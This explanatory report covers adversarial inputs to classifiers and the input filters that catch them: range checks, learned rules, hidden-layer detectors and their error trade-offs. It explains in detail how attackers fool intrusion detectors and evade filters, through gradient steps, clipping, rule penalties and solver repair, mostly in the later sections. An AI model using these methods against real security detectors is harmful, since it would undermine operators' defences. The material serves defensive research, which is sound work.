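# Filtering adversarial inputs by feature bounds and by a model's latent representation

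## What an adversarial input is and what a filter does

An input filter tests an input before a machine-learning model's answer is used. It accepts the input, rejects it, or sends it on for closer inspection. The simplest filters compare measured quantities with known limits, such as the highest packet rate a healthy device produces. Later filters examine the numbers the model computes on the way to its answer. Engineers use both kinds to catch broken or unfamiliar data. This report covers the harder case of data that somebody has prepared to fool the model.

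### Classifiers and adversarial inputs

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and returns a label f(x). Each number is a feature, one measured quantity. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 features, one brightness value per pixel, and its label might be a digit from 0 to 9. For a network connection, the features might be its duration and the number of bytes and packets it carried, and the label might be "benign" or "malicious". Most classifiers first compute a score for every label, then return the label with the highest score. In neural networks, a final step called softmax rescales the scores so that they add up to one, and people read the result as the model's confidence.

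An adversarial input is an input that somebody has made or altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong or does what its operator forbids. Research on images mostly uses a narrower definition, which Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, put in symbols. The attacker starts from a natural input x and looks for an x′ such that

‖x′ − x‖ < ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x).

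The double bars stand for a distance, often the largest change to any single pixel, and ε is the largest distance the attacker is allowed.

The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). The image classifier GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After the researchers added a faint pattern, GoogLeNet labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although a person sees no difference (the radiology overview *Convolutional neural networks* reprints the images with these figures). The pattern changed each pixel value by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

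To find the pattern, the researchers computed the gradient of the model's error with respect to the input, which gives for every pixel the direction of change that makes the error grow. They then moved every pixel by ε in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ), where J is the error.

Such tiny steps suffice because they add up across many features. Suppose a model multiplies each of n features by a weight of average size m and adds up the results. Changing every feature by ε in the harmful direction shifts the sum by ε·m·n. For a fixed ε, this shift grows with the number of features, and even a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them.

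The attacker can also choose which wrong label the classifier gives. *Can We Rely on AI?* (2023) describes an attack that made the network SqueezeNet label a golden retriever a "cabbage butterfly". The attack used public demonstration code, and the only significant edit was to change the target label from "great white shark". An altered image can still fool a classifier after it is printed. In a post on adversarial examples, OpenAI shows a picture of a washer that a classifier labels a "safe" even after someone has printed it on ordinary paper and photographed it with a phone.

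A botnet is a group of hijacked computers that a remote server controls. Each exchange with the server leaves a flow record, a short summary of one network connection. In *Hardening Random Forest Cyber Detectors Against Adversarial Attacks*, Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2019) trained random forests, which are collections of decision trees that vote, to recognise botnet flows in traffic from a Czech university. The forests detected 96.8% of the malicious flows. The researchers then raised up to four features of those flows: duration by 1 to 120 seconds, incoming and outgoing bytes by 1 to 1,024, and packets by 1 to 100. The average detection rate across 810 altered datasets fell to 25.7%.

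This required no gradient and no knowledge of the forests. A bot can wait a little longer and send some junk data and still work as before. The change must preserve the bot's function, but it hardly matters whether the change is visible, since nobody looks at single flow records. The researchers edited recorded features and recomputed dependent ones, such as bytes per second, but they did not run altered bots on a live network. The 25.7% figure therefore assumes that a real bot could produce each of the edited records.

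### The latent representation

A neural network reaches its label in layers. Carlini and Wagner, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, a study from 2017, write the i-th layer as

Fⁱ(x) = ReLU(Aᵢ · Fⁱ⁻¹(x) + bᵢ).

The layer takes the list of numbers from the layer before it, forms several weighted sums using the weights in the matrix Aᵢ, adds a constant to each (bᵢ), and replaces every negative result with zero. This last step is called ReLU. For example, an invented layer might have two units, constants of zero and the input (3, 1). If the first unit has weights 1 and −1, its sum is 2. If the second has weights −2 and 1, its sum is −5, which becomes 0. The next layer receives only the output, (2, 0).

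An input's latent representation at a hidden layer is the list of numbers that the layer computes for it, here (2, 0). In real networks the list may contain thousands of numbers. People who work on language models usually call these representations activations or hidden states.

The two panda pictures have nearly identical pixels but receive different labels, so their representations must diverge somewhere between the first layer and the last. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded from this that distance in a network's representation is a poor measure of distance as people perceive it. The divergence also gives a filter something to detect. A test on pixel values has almost nothing to work with, whereas a test on a hidden layer can be applied where the change has grown large. That test may still miss the altered panda, because its representation can closely resemble an ordinary gibbon's.

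### Accepted region, threshold and two kinds of error

A filter's accepted region is the set of inputs it lets through. If the filter sets a lower and an upper bound on every feature, this region is a box with one pair of sides per feature. Other filters compute an anomaly score s(x), which measures how far an input x lies from normal data, and accept x if s(x) ≤ t, where t is a threshold. Lowering t shrinks the accepted region.

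Bulusu, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020), in *Anomalous Instance Detection in Deep Learning*, describe the naive approach to detecting anomalies as marking out a region of normal behaviour and flagging whatever falls outside it. They argue that this works less well than it sounds because the boundary of normality is very hard to draw in a complicated feature space, the size of deviation that matters differs between applications, and attackers tend to disguise adversarial inputs as normal data. They also separate unintentional anomalies, such as a picture of something the model never learned, from intentional ones that an attacker designs against a particular model. A filter that flags whatever falls outside the normal region measures how unusual an input is, not whether someone designed it as an attack, so it will flag harmless but unusual inputs and pass attacks that look ordinary.

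The detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the filter flags, and the false-alarm rate (called the false-positive rate in many papers) is the share of legitimate inputs that it flags. Changing the threshold raises or lowers both rates together. The invented counts below are for a filter given 1,000 legitimate and 1,000 adversarial inputs.

| Threshold t | Legitimate inputs flagged | Adversarial inputs flagged | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
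|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 950 | 20% | 95% |
| 3 | 50 | 800 | 5% | 80% |
| 4 | 10 | 450 | 1% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 150 | 0.1% | 15% |

The best row for an operator depends on how much harm a missed attack does, how much harm a false alarm does, and how rare attacks are in the actual traffic. Some real filters have no good row. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt two detectors trained on examples of attacks and tested them on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. They found that detecting 70% of attacks meant raising false alarms on 40% of natural images.

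Operators often fix the false-alarm rate first and accept the resulting detection rate. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, did this for network intrusion detectors. Each threshold was set at the 99th percentile of the scores of known benign flows, so about 1% of benign traffic should raise an alarm. On new flows from the same days, the measured false-alarm rates were within 0.1 percentage points of that target. When Zaro set thresholds on earlier traffic and tested on later traffic, the rates rose to between 1.4% and 1.6%. A threshold set on past data can miss its target rate as legitimate traffic changes.

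Researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to compare filters without choosing a threshold. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one, so it is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Joining the rows of the table by straight lines gives an AUROC of about 0.94. Despite this high AUROC, the filter misses more than half of the attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate.

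Real detectors show wider gaps. Zaro trained XGBoost, a decision-tree method, on traffic without any port scans (probes for open entry points on a machine) and then tested it on port scans. The AUROC was 0.949, but the detection rate at 1% false alarms was only 10%. An anomaly detector trained only on benign flows reached an AUROC of 0.959 on floods of traffic meant to overwhelm a server, but flagged only 0.6% of them. Most of these attacks scored above most benign traffic but below the threshold, which was set at the most anomalous 1% of benign traffic. The AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that produce too many false alarms to be practical, so a detection rate at a stated false-alarm rate is more useful.

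### What the attacker knows

A detection rate also depends on how much the attacker knows about the filter. Carlini and Wagner use three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker attacks the model alone, unaware that a filter exists. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the filter's type and training method but doesn't have the trained filter or the exact training data. A perfect-knowledge attacker also has the filter's parameters and can search for an input that both fools the model and passes the filter.

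An attacker with limited knowledge of the system can train a substitute model on similar data, find inputs that fool the substitute, and try them on the real system. This often works because adversarial inputs transfer, meaning that an input that fools one model frequently fools another with the same task, even if the two were trained on different data.

Other writers classify attackers slightly differently. *RAID* (2020), a paper on a detector for images, distinguishes only between static attackers, who are unaware of the detector, and adaptive ones, who know it and its internal parameters. "Adaptive attack" is now the usual name for any attack designed with knowledge of the defence it must pass. Aldahdooh and colleagues separate knowledge of the filter from knowledge of the model, which may be complete (a white-box attack), restricted to the training data (grey-box) or limited to watching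 inputs and outputs (black-box). An attacker may have a full copy of a published model but know nothing about the filter that a company has put in front of it, or may know the filter's bounds from a technical standard but nothing about the model.

The levels also give an order for testing. Carlini and Wagner point out that a filter that fails against attackers who do not know about it will also fail the harder tests, so those can be skipped. Passing this first test is much less conclusive. The test with limited knowledge becomes useful when a filter withstands uninformed attackers but fails against fully informed ones, because it shows how much of the protection depends on keeping the details secret.

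### Rejecting, repairing and hardening

Filtering is one of three responses to adversarial inputs. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes a classifier that refuses to predict a label for any input a detector has judged adversarial. This avoids a wrong label but leaves the input without one, so the operator needs a plan for rejected inputs, including legitimate ones rejected by mistake.

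A filter can repair an input instead of rejecting it, so that the model still gives an answer. It cleans the input, for instance by removing noise from an image, before passing it to the model. This may remove the attacker's pattern, but legitimate inputs go through the same cleaning and may lose detail that the model needs.

The third response is to change the model. In adversarial training, developers add adversarial inputs with their correct labels to the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues did this early on with a network for handwritten digits, and its error rate on adversarial digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The test used the same method of attack as the training, so the result overstates how well the network resists attacks in general. The network's average confidence on the adversarial digits it still got wrong was 81.4%, so a filter that rejected low-confidence answers would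 have let many of them through.

Hardening also helped somewhat with the botnet flows. Apruzzese and colleagues raised detection of the altered flows from 25.7% to 49.9% by retraining on some of them, and to 51.5% by training on graded probabilities instead of "malicious" and "benign" labels. They also tried removing the four features that an attacker can alter. This stopped attackers from using those features to evade detection, but on unaltered traffic, the share of the detector's alarms that were correct fell from 97.7% to 85.0%.

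The best of these hardened detectors still missed half of the altered flows. Carlini and Wagner report that attempts to make image networks label adversarial inputs correctly had also mostly failed by 2017, and researchers turned to detecting and rejecting those inputs instead.

### The claim in "first line of defence"

Engineers call a filter a first line of defence partly because it acts before any person or program uses the model's output. A check on feature values can run before the model does. A check on a hidden layer has to wait until the model has computed that layer, but it can still run before the system opens a connection or carries out a command.

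The phrase also implies that the filter needs little enough computation to run on every input. Checking upper and lower bounds on the 20 features in the botnet study would take at most 40 comparisons per flow. A hidden-layer filter needs more computation, though it uses values that the model computes anyway.

A first line of defence has others behind it, perhaps a hardened model, a slower second check or a human analyst. The filter therefore only has to stop some attacks, or make them harder to carry out, without overwhelming the operator with false alarms. In the botnet study, Apruzzese and colleagues stopped at 120 extra seconds and 1,024 extra bytes because larger increases might produce flows unusual enough for another defence to catch. Even the possibility of such a defence limited the attack, though detection still fell to about a quarter.

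## Checking feature values against known bounds and rules

The filter that needs the least computation checks only the feature values, without running the model. Programmers used such checks long before machine learning, for instance to reject negative hours in a payroll program. The table lists the four kinds of check for flow records like those in the botnet study, from weakest to strongest, with invented examples.

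| Check | Rule | Record it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Type and format | Duration is a number | Duration "n/a" |
| Range of one feature | Port number lies between 0 and 65,535 | Port 70,000 |
| Allowed categories | Protocol is TCP, UDP or ICMP | Protocol "TPC" |
| Rule linking features | A UDP flow has no TCP flags | UDP flow with a SYN flag |

A type check catches a missing field or a shifted column, but it accepts a duration of minus five seconds because it is still a number. A range check rejects that duration, but range checks work only on features that measure a quantity. Many datasets also store categories as numbers. For example, Internet packets use 6 for TCP and 17 for UDP, the two main protocols for carrying data. A range check from 6 to 17 would accept 10, which stands for neither, so a feature like this needs a list of allowed values.

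Type, range and category checks test each feature separately, so they accept any combination of individually acceptable values, including combinations that cannot occur. For example, an internet packet has a header of at least 20 bytes, so a flow of 100 packets cannot total 40 bytes if the byte count includes headers. Both values are ordinary on their own, so only a rule that links the two features rejects the record. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) call such rules domain constraints in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*. Their example, shown in the table's last row, is based on the fact that TCP marks its packets with flags such as SYN, which opens a connection, while UDP has no such flags.

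The altered botnet flows would have passed all four checks. A rule comparing bytes per second with bytes divided by duration would have caught them if Apruzzese and colleagues had not recomputed bytes per second.

### Where the bounds come from

The most dependable bounds come from physics and technical specifications. A port number occupies 16 bits of a packet, so it cannot exceed 65,535, and a connection's duration cannot be negative. A legitimate input breaks these bounds only if it was measured or recorded incorrectly, so an alarm almost always indicates a real fault. But these bounds are loose, and physics, for example, sets no useful upper limit on how long a connection can last.

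An engineer who knows the system can set tighter limits in a schema, a written list of what each feature may contain. For example, if a company's sensors report every ten seconds, the schema can reject any sensor that sends a hundred reports in a minute. But someone has to write an entry for every feature and revise it when the company buys a different sensor.

The third source is the training data. A feature's smallest and largest values there become its bounds, and the categories that occur become its list of allowed values. This takes almost no work and gives tight bounds, but they describe only what has happened so far.

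### Data validation in production

Companies that run machine learning use all of these checks and call them data validation. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Breck et al., 2019) describes Google's system, which hundreds of product teams used to monitor several petabytes of data a day. Breck and colleagues reported one difficulty: machine-learning pipelines, the chains of programs that prepare data, train a model and deliver its answers, tend to keep running when the data look wrong. An ordinary program may crash on a malformed value, but a model returns an answer for any list of numbers of the right length.

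Google's open-source version is TensorFlow Data Validation. According to the TensorFlow project, the tool can create a schema by examining a dataset, and it finds anomalies both in training data and in the data a model receives in use. In an example from a TensorFlow guide, new data contain the value "Prcard" for a feature called payment_type. The schema doesn't include that value, so the tool reports an unexpected value in less than 1% of entries. An engineer then has to find out whether Prcard is a mistake or a new means of payment, and add it to the schema if it is new.

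The report on Prcard concerns a whole dataset, and the engineer can choose how much irregularity to tolerate. TensorFlow's published list of anomaly types includes a setting, min_domain_mass, for the share of values that must come from the allowed list. At 0.99, the tool ignores unlisted values until they exceed 1% of the total. This suits a team that wants to know when a data source has broken and has no time to investigate single odd entries. But a filter against attackers must judge each input separately, because one adversarial input may be the entire attack.

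Amazon's tool Deequ also profiles large datasets and suggests constraints, as *deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines* describes. The suggestions need checking because, according to *PrismaDV* (2026), a paper on generating such tests automatically, the rules both tools infer from sample data are often too strict or too general. Overly strict rules produce false alarms, and engineers who get too many stop paying attention. Overly general rules miss errors that someone familiar with the data would recognise. Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning*, reduced false alarms in a case study at a large technology company. Their method's precision, the share of alarms that point to a real problem, was on average 2.1 times that of an earlier method.

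A schema keeps out invalid data only if the system enforces it. *Powering An Ecosystem Of Pedagogical AI Agents* (2026) reports that its data platform for AI tutors accepted some events with missing fields, misnamed properties or invalid data types, although it should have rejected them with an error message. *OSynth* (2026), a collection of meetings for testing how well AI systems understand meetings, checks every stored file against a schema to catch malformed language-model output, such as a nickname where an identifier belongs. A final stage applies rules that link several files. For example, a virtual meeting can't have participants in the room, and no speaker may overlap with themselves in the recording. The developers chose to keep meetings that break these rules, but they publish the validator's warnings so that users can exclude those meetings.

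### What bounds taken from data cost

The false-alarm rate of a range check based on past data is easy to work out. Suppose a feature has taken n values so far, and the smallest and largest of them are its bounds. A new legitimate value arrives from the same source. If we rank all n + 1 values by size, the new one is equally likely to hold any rank, because nothing distinguishes it from the others. It breaks a bound only if it ranks first or last, so

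P(new value is out of range) = 2/(n + 1).

With n = 10,000 this is 0.02%, whether the values cluster around an average or spread over several orders of magnitude. The calculation assumes only that ties are negligible and that new values arise in the same way as old ones.

A filter checks many features, however, and one broken bound is enough to reject an input. For d independent features,

P(at least one value is out of range) = 1 − (1 − 2/(n + 1))ᵈ.

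With 10,000 past inputs and 1,000 features, about 18% of legitimate inputs fall outside the range of past values in at least one feature.

| Past inputs n | 10 features | 100 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
| 100,000 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% |

When the false-alarm rate is small, it is close to 2d/n for d features and n past inputs, so keeping the same rate with ten times as many features requires ten times as much data. An operator with 1,000 features who wants at most 1% false alarms needs about 200,000 past inputs.

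Real features are rarely independent, but the sum of their individual rates is still an upper limit on the true rate. That limit is 20% in the example with 10,000 inputs and 1,000 features. If many features rise and fall together, they tend to set their records on the same inputs, and the true rate is lower. Features with few possible values also set fewer records. Change over time raises the rate, because traffic that grows every month keeps exceeding its past maximum. In *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026), a study of how practitioners turn prototypes into working systems, two participants described testing models before deployment on data samples with week-by-week shifts like those they saw in production.

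Extreme values also make poor bounds because a single faulty reading can set them. If a broken clock once recorded a connection as lasting thirty years, the range check accepts thirty-year connections from then on. Engineers can avoid this by setting the bounds at, say, the 0.1st and 99.9th percentiles. But the check then flags 0.2% of each feature's legitimate values, and with 1,000 independent features, about 86% of legitimate inputs break at least one bound. Widening the bounds lowers the false-alarm rate but lets an attacker use more extreme values.

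### Learning rules that link features

Writing rules that link features by hand takes a lot of work because the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of features. Sheatsley and colleagues instead derived their rules from data, using an algorithm that Leslie Valiant published in 1984. The algorithm starts with every rule of a certain form and deletes each one that some observed input breaks.

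Two features of a network flow, its protocol and its service, illustrate the method. The protocol is TCP or UDP, and the service is SSH (remote login), DNS (looking up internet addresses) or NTP (setting clocks). In the example, SSH runs only over TCP and NTP only over UDP, while DNS can use either. The algorithm should learn these rules from four observed flows.

Every candidate rule, called a clause, has the form "the protocol is P, or the service is in the set S". There are two choices for P and six for S, which may contain one or two of the three services, so the algorithm starts with 12 clauses. It leaves out the set of all three services because every flow would satisfy that clause. The algorithm then reads the flows one at a time.

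| Flow read | Clauses it breaks, which the algorithm deletes | Clauses left |
|---|---|---|
| TCP, SSH | UDP or {DNS}; UDP or {NTP}; UDP or {DNS, NTP} | 9 |
| TCP, DNS | UDP or {SSH}; UDP or {SSH, NTP} | 7 |
| UDP, DNS | TCP or {SSH}; TCP or {NTP}; TCP or {SSH, NTP} | 4 |
| UDP, NTP | TCP or {DNS}; TCP or {SSH, DNS} | 2 |

Two clauses remain:

(protocol is TCP, or service is DNS or NTP) and (protocol is UDP, or service is SSH or DNS).

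A flow must satisfy both clauses. SSH over UDP breaks the clause that begins with TCP, and NTP over TCP breaks the one that begins with UDP. The other four combinations correctly pass. The algorithm needed no examples of invalid flows, which is an advantage because ordinary datasets don't contain any.

Features such as duration have too many possible values for this procedure, so Sheatsley and colleagues used a clustering program to group each continuous feature's values into a few intervals, which they treated as categories. Learning time still grows quickly with the number of features, because it is proportional to the number of observed inputs multiplied by the number of candidate clauses, and each additional feature multiplies the candidates. Even if a clause can include only one interval per feature, adding ten features with four intervals each multiplies the number of candidate clauses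 by about a million.

### Sound and complete rules

Sheatsley and colleagues call a set of rules sound if it accepts only inputs that are possible in the domain, and complete if it accepts all of them. An unsound set lets impossible inputs through, and an incomplete one raises false alarms. Each property is trivial to achieve alone, because an empty set of rules accepts everything and is therefore complete, while a set that rejects everything is sound.

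If Valiant's algorithm starts with all candidate clauses and the data contain no errors, its result is sound but may be incomplete. For example, if the data include no flow with DNS over TCP, the clause "UDP or {SSH}" survives, and the filter rejects DNS over TCP although it is legitimate. Errors in the data can make the filter accept inputs it should reject. If a logging fault records one SSH flow as UDP, the algorithm deletes the clause "TCP or {DNS, NTP}", and the filter accepts SSH over UDP from then on. Ranges taken from data have the same two weaknesses.

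Soundness can make a filter too strict in practice. Sheatsley and colleagues prove that when clauses may include all but one of a feature's values, the learned rules accept only exact copies of the observed inputs, so the filter would reject almost everything new. They therefore limit the number of values, k, that a clause includes for each feature. In their example, two features with four values each give 16 combinations, four of which are observed. The rules accept only those four with k = 3, five with k = 2, and seven with k = 1. A smaller k makes false alarms rarer but lets more impossible inputs through.

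Their experiments used k = 1, the most lenient setting and so the most favourable to an attacker. In the protocol-and-service example, k = 1 leaves six candidate clauses, and the four observed flows delete all of them, so the filter would accept SSH over UDP. In a dataset with 11 features, an input breaks a k = 1 clause only if all 11 of its values differ from those in the clause.

### How standard attacks fare against learned rules

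Sheatsley and colleagues tested such rules on two datasets. NSL-KDD, which derives from a collection published in 1999, contains 125,973 network flows for training and 22,544 for testing, each either benign or one of four types of attack. The researchers reduced its 41 features to 11 to make rule learning feasible, which lowered their model's accuracy from 77% to 70%. The phishing dataset describes 5,000 legitimate web pages and 5,000 that imitate other sites to steal passwords. A model using ten of the dataset's 48 features was more than 94% accurate. Valiant's algorithm found 5,330 clauses in the network data and 1,995 in the phishing data.

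Some of the clauses match what network engineers know. For example, if the receiver rejects a connection at once, the flow carries zero bytes, and a packet with the same source and destination address and port never gets a reply. Other clauses reflect the particular attacks in the data. One linked failed connections to a particular service with a spread over many destinations, a pattern that occurred almost only when attackers were probing a network. No protocol requires this pattern, so a learned rule may describe only how traffic behaved during one period.

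The researchers then attacked the models with full knowledge of their parameters. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the gradient step described in the previous section many times with a small ε. Each step moved the continuous features by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Categorical features switched from one value to another, because a protocol can't be partly TCP. The attack also had to keep every feature within the values already seen for the input's class. For example, the packet rate of a traffic flood had to stay between about 0.75 and 1 on the same scale, so that the input would still represent a flood.

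This last condition means that range and category checks based on the same data would have accepted every altered input. In both datasets, at least 60% of the altered inputs broke a learned rule after more than ten steps, and the highest share was 82%. The attack changes many features at once, each in the direction that misleads the model, without checking whether the new values can occur together. Stricter rules would have rejected at least as many inputs, since any input that fails at k = 1 also fails at every higher k.

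An attacker who knows the rules can try to repair a rejected input. Sheatsley and colleagues did this with DPLL, a search method that tries a value, follows its consequences and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. They first counted how many clauses each feature's value satisfied. They held the features with high counts constant and allowed those with the lowest counts to change, up to a fifth of all features (two in this case). DPLL then searched for values of those features that satisfied all the rules. For example, a UDP flow marked as SSH becomes valid if the protocol changes to TCP or the service changes to DNS.

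The search did not take the model into account, so repaired inputs were often valid but no longer fooled it. About 40% of the altered phishing inputs could not be repaired within the limit of two features. Enforcing the rules restored up to 34% of model accuracy, with the largest gain on the phishing data.

Sheatsley and colleagues counted an input as correctly classified if it still broke a rule after the repair. This is reasonable for an operator who discards rejected inputs, but rejections alone could then account for much or all of the 34%. The researchers also learned the rules from the complete datasets, including the test inputs from which the attacks started, so no unaltered input could break a rule and the experiment could not produce false alarms.

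Sheatsley and colleagues measured false alarms separately, with rules learned only from the training data. In the network data, 1.7% of the unaltered test inputs broke a rule, compared with 0.45% in the phishing data. The range formula predicts only about 0.02% for 11 features and 125,973 past flows. Thousands of rules give an input many more ways to fail than 11 pairs of bounds do, and the test flows may also have differed from the training flows. The researchers suggest that network operators use broken rules to pick out flows that deserve attention, and treat a rising rate of broken rules as a sign that traffic has changed.

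The 82% applies to an attack that ignores the rules while it alters the input. Sheatsley and colleagues also designed an attack that changes only the most influential feature at each step. After ten steps, at most 10% of its results broke a rule, against nearly 60% for PGD, and the repair succeeded almost every time. A year earlier, in *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, Sheatsley, McDaniel and Papernot (2020) had found that an attacker could still produce adversarial inputs when allowed to change only five randomly chosen features, and concluded that constraints do not appear to make a domain robust. Both findings can hold, because the 2020 paper showed that attacks within the rules exist and the 2021 paper showed that common attack programs often miss them. Checking the rules therefore helps against an attacker who runs such a program without adapting it.

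### Faults, careless attacks and the case of images

Checks on feature values reliably catch faults such as missing fields, wrong units and misspelt categories. They also catch attackers who edit one feature and forget to update another that depends on it, or who run standard attack software on data that must follow strict rules.

Images are the hardest case for these checks. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each a whole number from 0 to 255, and any combination of these values is a valid image. The altered panda from the previous section differs from the original by about one step per value. If the attacker rounds the altered values and limits them to between 0 and 255, the image passes any type or range check that the original passes. The phone photo of OpenAI's printed washer passes without these adjustments because a camera records only legal values.

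Bounds learned from image data hardly help. In a large photo collection, almost every pixel position is nearly black in some picture and nearly white in another, so the learned range is close to the full range. Handwritten digits are a small exception because their margins are blank. An attack that shifts every pixel would violate the learned bounds in the margins, but an attacker can avoid this by leaving the margins unchanged.

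Rules that link pixels are no easier to find. Sheatsley and colleagues use images as their standard example of a domain without constraints, though they note that the subject of a picture may impose some. Neighbouring pixels tend to resemble each other, but legitimate pictures sometimes break this pattern, so a filter that uses it needs a score and a threshold rather than a strict rule.

A filter can also apply rules to the labels that a model assigns. Sotgiu (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Detection-based Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, trained classifiers that predict several related labels for each picture, and wrote logical rules for how the labels depend on each other, such as that every cat is an animal. The filter computes how badly the predicted labels violate the rules and rejects the picture if the violation exceeds a threshold. In one test, an attacker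 unaware of the filter altered a picture of an albatross until the classifier labelled it "ostrich". The filter rejected the picture because its labels were no longer consistent with each other. An attacker who knew the rules kept altering the picture after the main label had changed, until the violation fell below the threshold and the filter accepted it.

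## Why an attacker who knows the bounds can stay inside them

Most of the attacks on learned rules in the previous section ignored the rules until the end. An attacker who knows the filter can take it into account from the first step. The argument that such an attacker gets through has three premises:

1. The filter accepts nearly all legitimate inputs, since its operator cannot afford many false alarms.
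2. The accepted region contains an input that serves the attacker's purpose and that the model gets wrong.
3. The attacker can find such an input and produce it in reality.

If all three premises are true, the attacker passes the filter and fools the model. The argument doesn't depend on how the filter works, so it applies to detectors on a model's hidden layers as well as range checks. But in some systems, one of the premises is false.

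### How strict a filter can afford to be

An operator can make a filter as strict as they like if they accept the false alarms. In *CaFA*, Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off on a bank's marketing call records. They used denial constraints, which are rules listing conditions that cannot all hold for a pair of records. Taking one record of the pair from the training data turns such a constraint into a rule for any new record. For comparison, they also ran Valiant's algorithm at its most lenient setting.

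The researchers tested the rules on 1,500 new records. They then randomly altered accepted records so that each broke a rule analysts had written by hand. One such rule is that a client the bank did not contact in the previous campaign has no recorded outcome for that campaign.

| Rule set | Number of rules | Legitimate records rejected | Invalid records caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial constraints, small set | 100 | 0.9% | 7.1% |
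| Valiant's algorithm | 51,000 | 0.9% | 7.9% |
| Denial constraints, medium set | 5,000 | 11.7% | 75.1% |
| Denial constraints, large set | 3.5 million | 85.6% | 100% |

The two rule sets that kept false alarms below 1% each let through more than 92% of the invalid records. The only set that caught every invalid record also rejected most of the bank's real clients.

Even a filter that caught every invalid record would let through the model's ordinary mistakes. Suppose that, of all legitimate inputs, the filter rejects 1% and the model mislabels 5%. Then at least 4% of legitimate inputs are both accepted and mislabeled. An attacker who doesn't care which error the model makes only has to find one of these inputs.

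Most attackers want a particular error, such as a malicious flow that the model labels "benign". The random forests in the botnet study missed 3.2% of unaltered malicious flows, so errors of this kind existed too. The model, the filter and the attack determine whether the accepted region contains an error that suits a given attacker.

### An example with three features

Suppose a detector labels an input malicious if 0.6a + 0.3b + 0.1c exceeds 0.5. A filter in front of the detector rejects any input with a feature outside the range from 0 to 1. The attacker starts with (0.9, 0.8, 0.5), which scores 0.83, so the detector labels it malicious.

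Setting b to −0.5 lowers the score to 0.44. The detector would label this input benign, but the filter rejects it. With b at 0, the lowest value the filter allows, the score is 0.59 and the detector catches the input again. The filter therefore stops an attacker who can change only b, but an attacker who can change all three features can submit (0.7, 0.1, 0), which scores 0.45 and lies within the bounds.

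Now suppose the attack works only if a is at least 0.85, perhaps because a measures how fast a bot sends traffic. The lowest score a working attack can get within the bounds is then 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.51, with b and c at 0. The detector catches every working attack that the filter accepts, even if the attacker knows all the weights and bounds. The argument fails here because its second premise is false. The filter helps, because without it the attacker could submit (0.85, −0.5, 0), which scores only 0.36.

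A weighted sum with positive weights is lowest when every feature is at its lower bound, so one calculation shows whether an evading input exists. This rarely works for neural networks, so researchers have to search for evading inputs, and a failed search does not prove that there are none.

### The filter as one more constraint

Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, give the usual form of this search for images: find the x′ closest to the original x that receives the label the attacker wants. A filter adds a condition, and so does the need for a working attack. If y* is the wanted label, the attacker's problem is to

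minimise ‖x′ − x‖ such that f(x′) = y*, x′ ∈ A and x′ ∈ W.

Here A is the accepted region, and W is the set of inputs that serve the attacker's purpose and that somebody can build. For a filter with an anomaly score s and threshold t, x′ ∈ A means s(x′) ≤ t. For a range check with lower bounds lᵢ and upper bounds uᵢ, it means lᵢ ≤ xᵢ′ ≤ uᵢ for every feature i. If nobody will look at the input, as with flow records, the attacker can ignore the distance and use any x′ that meets the three conditions.

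A gradient attack obeys a range check by clipping. After each step, it moves any feature that has crossed a bound back to that bound:

xᵢ′ ← min(uᵢ, max(lᵢ, xᵢ′)).

The next table applies this to the three-feature example. Each step lowers every feature by 0.1, and we assume the attack works only if feature a is at least 0.7.

| Step | a | b | c | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
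| 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.48 |

Clipping holds a at 0.7 from step 3 on and c at 0 in step 6, and the other features change more to compensate. Clipping takes two comparisons per feature, the same number as the filter. The attack by Ben-Tov and colleagues clips in every round. It also rounds whole-number features and switches categorical ones from one valid value to another, so its results pass type, range and category checks.

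Rules that link features need more than clipping. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, subtract a penalty for each broken rule from the quantity that the attack tries to increase:

(model's error on x′) − (sum of penalties for broken rules).

The penalty is zero if x′ satisfies the rule and otherwise measures how far x′ is from satisfying it. For example, a web address must be at least as long as the host name it contains. If an altered record has a 30-character host name and a 25-character address, the penalty could be 5, and the gradient then pushes the two lengths towards satisfying the rule. When a rule defines one feature in terms of others, the attack recomputes that feature after every step, much as Apruzzese and colleagues recomputed bytes per second.

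Ben-Tov and colleagues first change an input until the model gets it wrong, without enforcing the rules that link features. They then use a logic solver to change as few features as possible so that the input obeys every rule.

### False readings that agree with each other

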